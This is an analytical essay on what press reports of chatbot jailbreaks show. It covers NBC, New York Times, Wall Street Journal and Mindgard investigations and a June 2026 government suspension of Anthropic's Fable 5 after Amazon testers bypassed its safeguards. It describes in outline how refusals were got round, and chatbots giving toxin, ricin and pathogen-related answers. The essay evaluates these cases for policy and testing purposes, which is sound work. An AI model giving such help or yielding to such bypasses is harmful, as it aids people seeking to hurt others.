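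Those are fair descriptions of what the testers demonstrated, but they don't show what would have happened if someone had used the technique on a harder target. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only get answers to probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones. A single safe example could come from any of the three. Anthropic classified the reported bypasses of Fable 5 as minor, and its finding that weaker models could do the same tasks is consistent with that. But the finding covers only the tasks in the report, and weaker models would match Fable 5 on an easy task even if the bypass were universal.

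The developer can best settle the matter by privately trying the technique on harder tasks and comparing the results with those of a helpful-only model. Suppose the helpful-only model completes 60% of a set of difficult attacks. If the bypassed product completes 2%, the technique gives access to very little of that ability. If it completes 50%, there is a serious problem that the harmless example did not reveal. A government institute with the right access could run the same test, so the public would not have to rely on the developer's word.

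Outsiders can also choose more informative examples that are still safe. In cybersecurity, they could plant flaws of increasing difficulty in code that nobody uses, including some that no public tool or older model can find. If a bypassed model found the hardest ones, it would show an ability beyond the baseline without putting any real system at risk. Nikolić and colleagues single out cybersecurity as a field where researchers could grade harmful tasks reliably, and ask developers to give researchers access to models without safety training. In biology, the equivalent test would often require laboratory work that, for the most dangerous tasks, no responsible researcher would do.

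## Press investigations and the developers' replies

In four investigations between October 2025 and September 2026, news organisations reported that chatbots had given answers about weapons to reporters, scientists, security researchers or ordinary users. The developers replied each time, but often to a different claim from the one the reporters had the best evidence for.

### NBC News and OpenAI's models

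NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports the results of trying one short bypass prompt on five OpenAI models.

| Model | How people could use it | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Free download | 243 of 250 (97.2%) |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT, as an older option | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT, after reaching the limit on GPT-5 | 49% |
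| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5 refused all twenty test requests, but this gives only limited reassurance. Free users could send ten messages in five hours before ChatGPT switched them to GPT-5-mini, which complied about half the time. The sample was also small, so a model that answered 14% of such requests would have about a 5% chance of refusing all twenty.

The rates cover more than weapons questions, because the reporters also asked about topics such as defrauding a bank. They tried the same prompt on the latest Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok models with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and all of them declined. That shows only that this prompt didn't work on those models. Cisco later used other techniques to get unsafe answers from Claude, Gemini and Grok.

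Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Many individual steps looked correct to her but seemed to come from different sources, and she thought they were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told NBC News that leading models were "dramatically expanding the pool of people who have access to rare expertise". The two experts don't necessarily disagree, because Donoughe was talking about leading models in general, while Batalis was judging ten answers from one model that anyone could download.

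OpenAI replied that asking for help with mass harm violates its usage policies, that it may ban people who keep asking, and that it constantly improves its models and invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. NBC News had sent OpenAI its findings after one such invitation in August. NBC News did not publish the prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several of the models.

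The implications of these results for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depend on how the company had classified each model. In June 2025, two months after o4-mini's release, OpenAI's head of safety systems said he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High, according to Fortune (2025). This implies that o3 had not reached High, and presumably neither had o4-mini, a smaller model of the same generation. If so, the 93% result doesn't call the framework's safeguard promise into question, but it does undercut OpenAI's public claim that o4-mini had passed its "most rigorous safety program".

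The GPT-5-mini result is more awkward for OpenAI. In August, the company had decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. If that decision extended to GPT-5-mini, a 49% success rate with a simple prompt is good evidence that one layer of the required safeguards was weak. OpenAI would then have had to investigate, because it had promised to check evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected. It could still have argued that monitoring and account bans made up for the weakness.

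### The safety argument for the open-weight models

The highest success rate in bypassing safeguards, which was for the gpt-oss models, contradicts OpenAI's safety argument least, because OpenAI based its case for releasing them on how little they could do for an attacker who had removed the refusals. OpenAI did train both models to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks, but once people had downloaded them, it could not add safeguards, ban users or take the models back. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing.

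OpenAI ran its usual capability tests on gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, and found it below the company's indicative thresholds for High in all three areas of the framework. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI then retrained the model to be as harmful as possible in biology and chemistry, and separately in cybersecurity, using its own training tools, which it considers the best in the field. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even these versions fell short of High. OpenAI had also filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and this may partly explain the result.

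OpenAI also asked whether the release would give attackers better biological help than other open models already did. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the retrained gpt-oss-120b without any special training.

NBC News' 97.2% figure is compatible with the argument because OpenAI had already assumed an attacker who faced no refusals. A prompt that removes nearly all refusals gives an attacker no more than OpenAI had assumed. The figure shows that OpenAI's training against jailbreaks failed against a simple one. This matters to companies that build products on these models because, according to the model card, they may need to add their own safeguards.

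Contradicting OpenAI's argument would require evidence that the models could meaningfully help a novice. Batalis's review is the only evidence on this question in the NBC News story, and it fits OpenAI's conclusion. But she read only ten answers, and nobody tried to follow them.

There are better reasons to doubt the argument than the success rate. OpenAI's tests may have missed abilities that attackers will find with later tools, and nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. Another weakness is that the argument compares the model with other open models, and any baseline set by competitors' products rises with each release.

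### Scientists' transcripts in The New York Times

The New York Times published its investigation in April 2026. The version republished by The Star, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), describes more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the Times.

An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. He said the chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment, planned an attack with it, and answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. A confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the chatbot. The company added safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. His account is a warning about what the model he tested could do, but it doesn't show what the public could get from the released product.

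Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared conversations with chatbots from three companies. Google's Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock. Anthropic's Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin to sterilise rodents, which Esvelt thought a biologist could easily adapt to people. OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to model how biological material spreads through the air, but then modelled how pollen would spread over a large city. Another scientist, who stayed anonymous, got 8,000 words from Google's Deep Research tool on making a virus that once caused a pandemic. He said the answer contained errors but could still have helped someone significantly.

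The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced attackers often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus but worried about experienced people using AI.

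Kuhn and Palacios were therefore mainly concerned about experts. The lower biological thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic refer to people with basic technical training, so a model could worry Kuhn and Palacios without reaching those thresholds.

All three companies said the conversations lacked enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found Gemini's answers to Esvelt publicly available and harmless. It said the answers came from an earlier model and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, including the one for the virus. OpenAI said that the pollen example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act. She also said that Anthropic had set its refusals in biology aggressively and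 accepted that they would turn away some innocent users.

The reporters also ran two tests. After they tried a standard bypass, ChatGPT discussed details of a lethal virus that Esvelt had used in a 2023 demonstration for the White House. Claude refused to discuss an agricultural pathogen but suggested continuing with an older version, which then described the conditions in which the pathogen would do the most damage to a crop. Sanderford said that Anthropic had designed this switch on purpose because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. In this test, the older model gave an answer that the newer one had withheld, though Sanderford's claim may be true on average.

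### Real users in The Wall Street Journal

The Wall Street Journal's July 2026 investigation, unlike the others, examined real use instead of a test. Its main finding, according to Pearl (2026) in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, was that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT for help with bioweapons or poisons in the summer of 2025, mostly poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies.

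Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* reports that OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of these requests to ChatGPT. Some users still got step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. A longer summary in Romanian, Antena 3's *WSJ*, adds that people asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions, and that sources familiar with those conversations couldn't tell whether the users meant harm or were only testing the chatbots.

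These exchanges are in one respect better evidence than a press test, because some of the users may have been the people the safeguards are meant to stop, and they used the product as it was, with whatever skill they had. But the Journal could count only the users OpenAI knew about. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so a few hundred known cases are little guide to how many OpenAI missed. The expert review covered accuracy and, according to the employees, usability, but it did not compare the answers with what the same users could have found elsewhere.

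OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the police. Antena 3 describes one user who received detailed instructions for making ricin, a poison, and later wrote about intending to kill their parents. OpenAI says it notifies the authorities when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to others, and a stated plan to kill two particular people seems to meet that standard. US federal law does not require such a report. The Preparedness Framework would not cover the case either, because the harm falls far below its definition of severe harm. This may have been the most serious failure described in the four investigations, and it had little to do with the framework or with uplift in weapons capable of mass harm.

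OpenAI told the Journal that it trains its models to refuse requests for help hurting people and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. Herald Business quotes a spokesperson saying that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger". That reply is about the safeguards and implies that they used to be weaker.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports, from the Journal's account, that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025. GPT-5 came out in August, so some of the answers may have come from it while OpenAI was still treating it as High, when the framework required adequate safeguards. The bans show that OpenAI was monitoring use, but whether the monitoring was adequate depends on how much each user learned before OpenAI stopped them.

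### Mindgard's tests of Kimi

In September 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, had bypassed the safeguards of two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that Mindgard discovered the bypass in July while testing Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. After the bypass, the models discussed biological weapons and assassinations, and offered recommendations and further ideas of their own.

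Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information would work, so its findings support the claim that the safeguards failed but leave open whether the model gave dangerous help. Mindgard also warned that hackers could use a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 to run code on connected computers and reach the internet. That threat doesn't depend on whether the model knows any biology, and researchers could test it directly.

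Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the findings internally and talking to Mindgard, and that it welcomed outside testing. Unlike the American companies, it did not argue that the answers were harmless. This was a reasonable response to a report that had not shown the answers were dangerous, but it does not tell readers what Moonshot thinks the models can do. Moonshot also has fewer remedies than a company that runs its model only on its own servers. Around the same time, Anthropic said it had detected and disrupted attempts to use one of its models for work that could support biological weapons, which a developer cannot do for copies that people run on their own machines.

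### From a bypass to a broken promise

None of these investigations spells out an argument that a developer violated its framework, but readers can easily infer one. In 2024, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) were already complaining that headlines made sophisticated biological weapons seem within reach of anyone with a chatbot and bad intentions. The inference from a bypass to a breach goes like this:

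1. Someone bypassed the model's safeguards.
2. The answers were accurate.
3. Accurate answers would help an attacker.
4. The developer had promised to prevent this.
5. Therefore, the developer broke its promise.

NBC News has the best evidence for the first premise, that safeguards were bypassed, because it counted successes across hundreds of attempts. The premise is less certain in the other reports. Esvelt is a scientist interested in viruses and often wrote as one, and a model that answers a scientist's question may be doing what its developer intended. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models to judge whether an answer would be safe instead of only whether the request looks suspicious, so it may intend them to give general answers to alarming questions. A reporter therefore has to show that the developer meant to block the answer.

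The second premise usually rests on a small, unrepresentative sample. Batalis read ten answers out of hundreds, and the scientists who spoke to the Times chose which conversations to share. Such a sample can show what a model can do, but not how it typically answers. Reading the answers is also a limited test, because an expert can recognise a familiar method as correct but may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar one would work.

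The investigations support the third premise least, because none of them measured what the same person could have done without the model. Donoughe argues that an expert with infinite patience is more useful than no expert, which is a good reason to expect some benefit. But the benefit could be small, and the Active Site trial found no clear advantage for novices who had such help in a laboratory. If the promise concerns novices, evidence that an experienced biologist would benefit is not enough to support the premise.

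Developers promise to keep the remaining risk low enough, by a standard that varies between companies, and the fourth premise misdescribes that promise. According to *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of continued help, so it concentrated on detecting long-running misuse instead of blocking every dangerous question. A single dangerous answer is compatible with that plan, but hundreds given to one user over two months without OpenAI noticing would be strong evidence that the plan had failed.

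Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would depend on the model's classification. Reporters with good evidence for the third premise could also challenge that classification, and that would be a more important finding than a failed refusal.

### From no uplift to no breach

Developers often argue that the framework exists to prevent a meaningful increase in anyone's ability to cause harm, and that the answers caused no such increase, so nothing important has gone wrong.

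Readers usually have to take on trust a developer's claim that its model's answers were harmless. Biologists employed by Google judged Gemini's answers harmless, and the Times' article doesn't compare those answers with what a search would have produced. Developers also can't treat a report's failure to show uplift as proof that there was none.

The argument also leaves out the developer's obligation to the public. If a model is over the threshold, the developer must provide adequate safeguards whether or not the first person to get past them learned anything useful. The developer therefore has to examine the bypass technique even if the published answer was harmless.

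A narrower version of the argument works if the developer has good evidence that the model cannot give dangerous help even with its refusals removed, because a bypass would then not produce such help. OpenAI had such evidence for gpt-oss. For a model above the threshold, OpenAI would have to argue that its other safeguards were still adequate.

An evaluator with more access than a journalist can examine both whether safeguards can be bypassed and whether the model has dangerous capabilities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of one OpenAI model, including one with no biological safeguards, one without the separate classifiers and some with all safeguards active. SecureBio used the version without biological safeguards to measure biological capability directly, and found that the model was highly capable but did not clearly surpass its predecessors.

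SecureBio also found that an early version without classifiers rarely refused requests about evading screening, which earlier OpenAI models had refused. The versions with full safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused even without classifiers. A journalist using the finished product would have seen only refusals and missed the weakness.

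### Which claim each reply answers

The companies' standard replies are easier to assess once it is clear which claim each one addresses.

| Reply | Claim it answers | When it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| "Publicly available" | Dangerous help | The same person could have found and combined the information with about as much effort |
| "Not actionable" | Dangerous help | The relevant users could not act on the answer, even after follow-up questions |
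| "An older model" | Failed safeguard | Users can no longer get the old model, and the new one resists the same technique |
| "Against our usage policy" | Neither, by itself | Enforcement stops violators before they have learned enough to cause harm |

The claim that information is publicly available is most convincing when someone other than the developer makes it. Batalis told NBC News that scientific papers include detailed methods so that others can repeat the work, and that anyone can find the same information through Google. This argument works well for a list of pathogens or a standard procedure, but less well for an 8,000-word protocol that brings scattered material together, because the time saved may itself be uplift.

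Police accused a physician in India of trying to extract ricin for an attack, and an investigator said the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-assisted search. OpenAI again replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already online. This may be correct, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot should have given him that information.

The reply that an answer was "not actionable" has good support for gpt-oss-120b, since an independent expert found that its instructions would probably not work as a whole. It has less support for the virus protocol, which its recipient thought could help despite the errors. The reply also assumes that the user stops at the first answer, but a user who asks why a step failed may eventually get usable instructions.

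The reply that reporters tested an older model is weak because companies don't always withdraw old models promptly. NBC News tested o4-mini while people could still choose it in ChatGPT, and Claude directed the Times to an earlier version. Google said its newest models refuse the more serious requests, which reporters can check by making those requests again. This is worth checking because the Times also mentioned a new report that had found Google's latest model worse than its leading rivals at refusing high-risk biological prompts. OpenAI similarly told the Journal that its safeguards had become stronger, and that claim needs the same check.

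Sanderford's reply can also bear on the claim about dangerous capability. She defended sending users to an older Claude by saying it was less likely to provide harmful information. That defense relies partly on how the older model behaves, not only on its refusals. If the older model lacks the relevant ability, it needs weaker safeguards, but the developer then has to support that claim about capability with more than the model's age.

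Replying that a request is "against our usage policy" is an adequate answer only if the developer enforces the policy, since an attacker won't obey it voluntarily. OpenAI told NBC News that it might ban someone who repeatedly asked harmful questions, and the users in the Journal's report did lose their accounts. But a ban comes too late to stop someone who needed only one recipe, and it doesn't affect people who run a downloaded gpt-oss model, because they don't need an account.

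Developers also often reply that a bypass is narrow, or that competing models can do the same thing. Both replies became central to the dispute over Fable 5.

### Denying uplift after a precautionary determination

A developer that adds safeguards because it cannot rule out dangerous help will find it difficult to claim, when someone bypasses them, that the model gave no such help. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High capability only as a precaution. If a reporter had bypassed the safeguards on that version and OpenAI had replied that there was no uplift, the reply would have conflicted with OpenAI's reason for adding them.

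The reply would be consistent if it concerned only the published answer. A model may be able to give dangerous help and still write a useless answer, so a company can dismiss that answer while worrying about what the model could do. Sanderford's comments to the Times are consistent in this way. She denied that Claude's toxin recipe gave anyone what they needed to act, but defended refusals strict enough to inconvenience innocent users.

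It would be inconsistent if OpenAI meant that the model could not help an attacker. Its own tests had not established that before release, and a newspaper transcript could hardly do so afterwards. Some invented figures show why. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is over the threshold. If it is, there is a 60% chance that a handful of bypassed answers will look useless anyway. If it isn't, the chance is 95%. After seeing useless answers, the company should lower its estimate from 10% to

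(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

If a 10% chance was enough to justify the safeguards, a 6.6% chance probably is too. The company would then still need them and have reason to treat the bypass as a failure.

A company might run a large trial, find that its model gives novices no meaningful help, and lower the model's classification. It could then cite the trial if the safeguards were later bypassed. According to the Journal, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating within months of release. A lower rating can support a denial of uplift only if the company explains what it learned. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has a better estimate of the danger or has become more willing to accept it.

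Without such evidence, the company has to account for its safeguards. It can say how many kinds of request the technique works on, whether monitoring detected the tester, and how long the technique kept working after the company learned of it. OpenAI could have told NBC News all of this about GPT-5-mini without taking a position on whether the model could help anyone build a weapon.

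## The Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic told the US government that a bypass of Claude Fable 5 was narrow and that other models could do the same things. The government forced the model offline anyway. The two sides were mostly addressing different questions, since officials worried about what the model could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic described what one bypass had got the model to do.

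### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. The same day, it gave a few partners in Project Glasswing access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for organisations that use such models to find and repair flaws in their own software. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic described Fable as similar in capability to Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had judged in April to be too good at finding vulnerabilities for general release. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

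Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the model's first days. Amazon's researchers reported a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's later summary, they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass, and that the government heard about it almost by accident. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House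 ended Anthropic's Fable*.

On June 12, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with officials in several calls. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls by letter, requiring a licence for any foreign national to use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

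### The government's case

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, made the argument publicly on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he said that Fable 5 is Mythos behind guardrails, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He reasoned that anyone who gets past the guardrails can therefore use the cyberweapon, which he found hard to call anything but serious.

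Anthropic's statements support the premises. According to SecurityWeek, the company wrote at launch that the uplift from Mythos-level capabilities "is valuable to many adversaries" and that it expected them to try to get around its safeguards. It has said that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. On this view, the public release was acceptable only because of the safeguards, so a safeguard failure matters more in Fable 5 than in a weaker model. An administration official gave Axios a similar reason for acting against one company, saying that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

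The government's case is stronger as an argument for precaution. On June 12 officials did not know how well the technique would work on harder targets. Developers apply safeguards to models when they cannot rule out a danger, and a government could suspend a model for the same reason while someone tests the technique. If the bypass could help criminals attack banks, a few weeks offline would do little harm by comparison. But the suspension also harmed security, because it took the models away from people using them to repair software.

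Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also reports a much stronger claim by officials, that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If that is right, Anthropic's reply fails. But nobody has published evidence for it, and Axios' sources said only that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos.

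The two sides disagree about what happened on the calls. Sacks says that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official adds that Anthropic knew a bypass could happen and released Fable 5 anyway. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release, and a source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts of the calls may be honest, since an executive who argues that there is nothing to fix can sound as if he is refusing to fix something. Either way, how Anthropic behaved on the calls is not evidence of what the bypass could do for an attacker.

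The government may have had other reasons to act. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when discussing the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Such concerns would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. They also make the order a poor measure of how serious the bypass was.

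### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic replied within hours. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the flaws in the demonstration as minor, relatively simple and already known, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. The company called the technique narrow and non-universal. It said that perfect resistance to bypasses was probably impossible for any developer at present, and that it had planned to make bypasses either narrow or very expensive and to catch successful ones through monitoring. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to support that monitoring. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, new releases across the industry would essentially stop.

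By June 30, Anthropic had reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. It wrote that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, had identified the same vulnerabilities. It named eight models that had tried to reproduce the exploit demonstration, and all of them succeeded, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and involved only routine defensive work.

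The first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so one of the outputs was closer to what the safeguards target than readers would have thought on June 12. This does not make the output dangerous, because defenders also write such code to check that a repair works, and an attacker could have got this code from Haiku 4.5.

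### Katie Moussouris's reading

The only detailed outside account of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, whose company, Luta Security, helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Anthropic shared the report with her privately and asked for her opinion, and that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which Moussouris says Anthropic is not paying her.

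According to Moussouris, Fable 5 refused a direct request to examine the test code but complied when the testers asked for a different kind of help with it. The testers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes her as saying that a further multistage process could turn such scripts into proof-of-concept code, which shows that an attack on a flaw works. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports her overall conclusion that the testers had used capabilities defenders need.

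Her description is good evidence that the demonstration was modest. She has relevant expertise and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency that issued the order. But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she had opposed broad export controls on security work long before this dispute. She spent years helping to negotiate exemptions for defenders under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. Her account would be better supported if a second reader, chosen by neither side, confirmed it.

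Moussouris's claim that there was no jailbreak is less convincing. The model refused a plain request and the testers then got related help another way, which fits the usual meaning of a bypass. She thinks Fable 5 should do this work for defenders, so her objection is to what Anthropic chose to block. Anthropic accepts that its safeguards would normally block the behaviour and calls the case borderline. It therefore agrees with her that the output was harmless, but not that the model was working as intended.

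Many other specialists sided with Anthropic. SC Media reports that a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the controls. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that the signatories accepted that these models can find flaws and write working exploits, but said that other models can too. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report. The letter therefore offers expert opinion on what other models can do and on the policy, but does not independently assess Amazon's findings.

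### Does a narrow bypass expose the whole model?

Sacks is right that Fable 5 contains the dangerous ability, but his argument holds only if the bypass also unlocks it. Because the two products share a model, every answer that Fable 5 writes itself, even a harmless one, comes from the model behind Mythos 5. Reports that Amazon "accessed Mythos" may mean only that Amazon received such an answer.

Anthropic plausibly explains how a bypass could unlock very little. Its classifiers block some probably harmless requests as a precaution, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A user can get an answer to a request within the margin while the classifiers still block requests to build a chain of exploits.

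The explanation shows that a bypass can be narrow, but only tests on harder tasks could show whether this one was. Anthropic's June 12 statement relies instead on how little the demonstration achieved and on thousands of hours of earlier testing that had found no universal bypass. The June 30 post says flatly that the technique exposed no Mythos-level capability, but it describes comparisons only on the tasks in Amazon's report.

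Even so, Anthropic is probably right. It would be surprising if Amazon had found in two or three days what other testers had missed for so long. The researchers were raising an alarm, so they had reason to include their most worrying result, though they may have withheld it for safety. The government also eventually accepted a fix that included a classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report, which would have been a strange remedy if officials still believed the technique bypassed all the safeguards. These reasons suggest that a proper test would find a narrow bypass, but they are weaker evidence than the test itself would be.

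### What the weaker models' results show

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the demonstrated outputs gave an attacker no uplift. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit code, an attacker gains nothing by getting it from Fable 5 instead.

Tasks that even Haiku 4.5 can do are too easy to distinguish a narrow bypass from a universal one, so they provide almost no evidence about what else the technique might release. Anthropic also doesn't report how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance its testers gave. For an attacker searching thousands of programs, it would matter a lot whether a model finds a flaw on the first attempt or needs twenty.

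Anthropic's result can also be read as evidence of weak safeguards. If several public models give the same help, either the help is harmless or all of those models need better safeguards. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine". His account suggests that attackers didn't need Fable 5 for this, but also that another Anthropic model had weak safeguards. It is also consistent with Jassy's concern about all frontier models.

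The officials answered that other models fall below the bar set by Mythos. That is a good reason to demand stronger safeguards for Fable 5 than for GPT-5.5. But it concerns the underlying model's ability, which nobody disputed, and doesn't show that Amazon's testers had obtained any help above that bar.

### What outsiders can check

Neither the Amazon report nor the order is public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The government does not normally publish such letters. Bloomberg obtained a copy of this one, but Anthropic says it gave no details of the security concern, so publishing it might not reveal much about that concern. Members of Congress seem to have known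 little more than the public. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, a letter to Lutnick that Rep. Liccardo's office posted, relies on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts.

The government's own tests are not public either. In *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Axios reported that a US official said the government had run tests. The official also said that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, did not think Anthropic's first changes were good enough.

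| Claim | Who makes it | What outsiders would need |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass opened Mythos's full cyber abilities | Officials, in Fox Business | Results from harder tasks |
| Weaker models match the demonstration | Anthropic | The test code from Amazon's report |
| The testers did ordinary defensive work | Moussouris and Anthropic | Amazon's report |
| Anthropic's first changes were inadequate | A US official, in Axios | The government's test results |

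To repeat Anthropic's comparison, outsiders would need the code that Amazon's researchers used, especially the new code in which they had planted flaws.

There may also be evidence that Moussouris has not seen. She read one report, but at least five other companies contacted officials. Even Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #2*, which is scathing about the order, concedes that until someone verifies the technical claims, nobody can rule out that the White House was right.

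The public evidence so far indicates that a safeguard failed in a minor way and that the outputs described by named sources gave no uplift over other models. The claims of something worse come from unnamed officials and from Sacks, who was repeating what people inside and outside government had told him. This sourcing is a reason to doubt them, but the full extent of what the technique could have done is still unknown.

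### The earlier claim by Pliny

A red-teamer known as Pliny the Liberator had announced a different bypass shortly after Fable 5's launch. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what were supposedly the model's hidden instructions. Pliny's claim is separate from that of Amazon's researchers, and evidence for or against one is not evidence about the other.

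Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said Pliny had only got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. The classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses run separately, so they stay on even when a user gets past a refusal. Anthropic added that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous content.

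If Anthropic is right about where the outputs came from, the screenshots are weak evidence that Fable 5 gives dangerous help, but they may still show that its trained refusals failed. Anthropic avoided that conclusion by defining a true jailbreak as one that gets past the core safeguards and also gives meaningful help with something like a weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. This definition combines the claim that safeguards were bypassed with the claim that the model gave dangerous help.

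On June 30 Anthropic used a broader definition of jailbreaks, describing them as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and said that those reported so far for Fable 5 were minor. By that definition, Schneier could fairly write in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone had bypassed the model's restrictions, even though Anthropic had earlier denied a jailbreak. Readers need to know how a company defines a jailbreak to understand what it has denied.

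### What changed when Fable 5 returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. An attacker could keep trying until one attempt got through, but if Anthropic is right, the answer would be of little use. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, not to new ones.

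The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic's post doesn't give a figure for the increase. At launch, at least 95% of sessions ran without switching to the fallback model. A comparable figure for the new version would show how much more often sessions switch since the fix.

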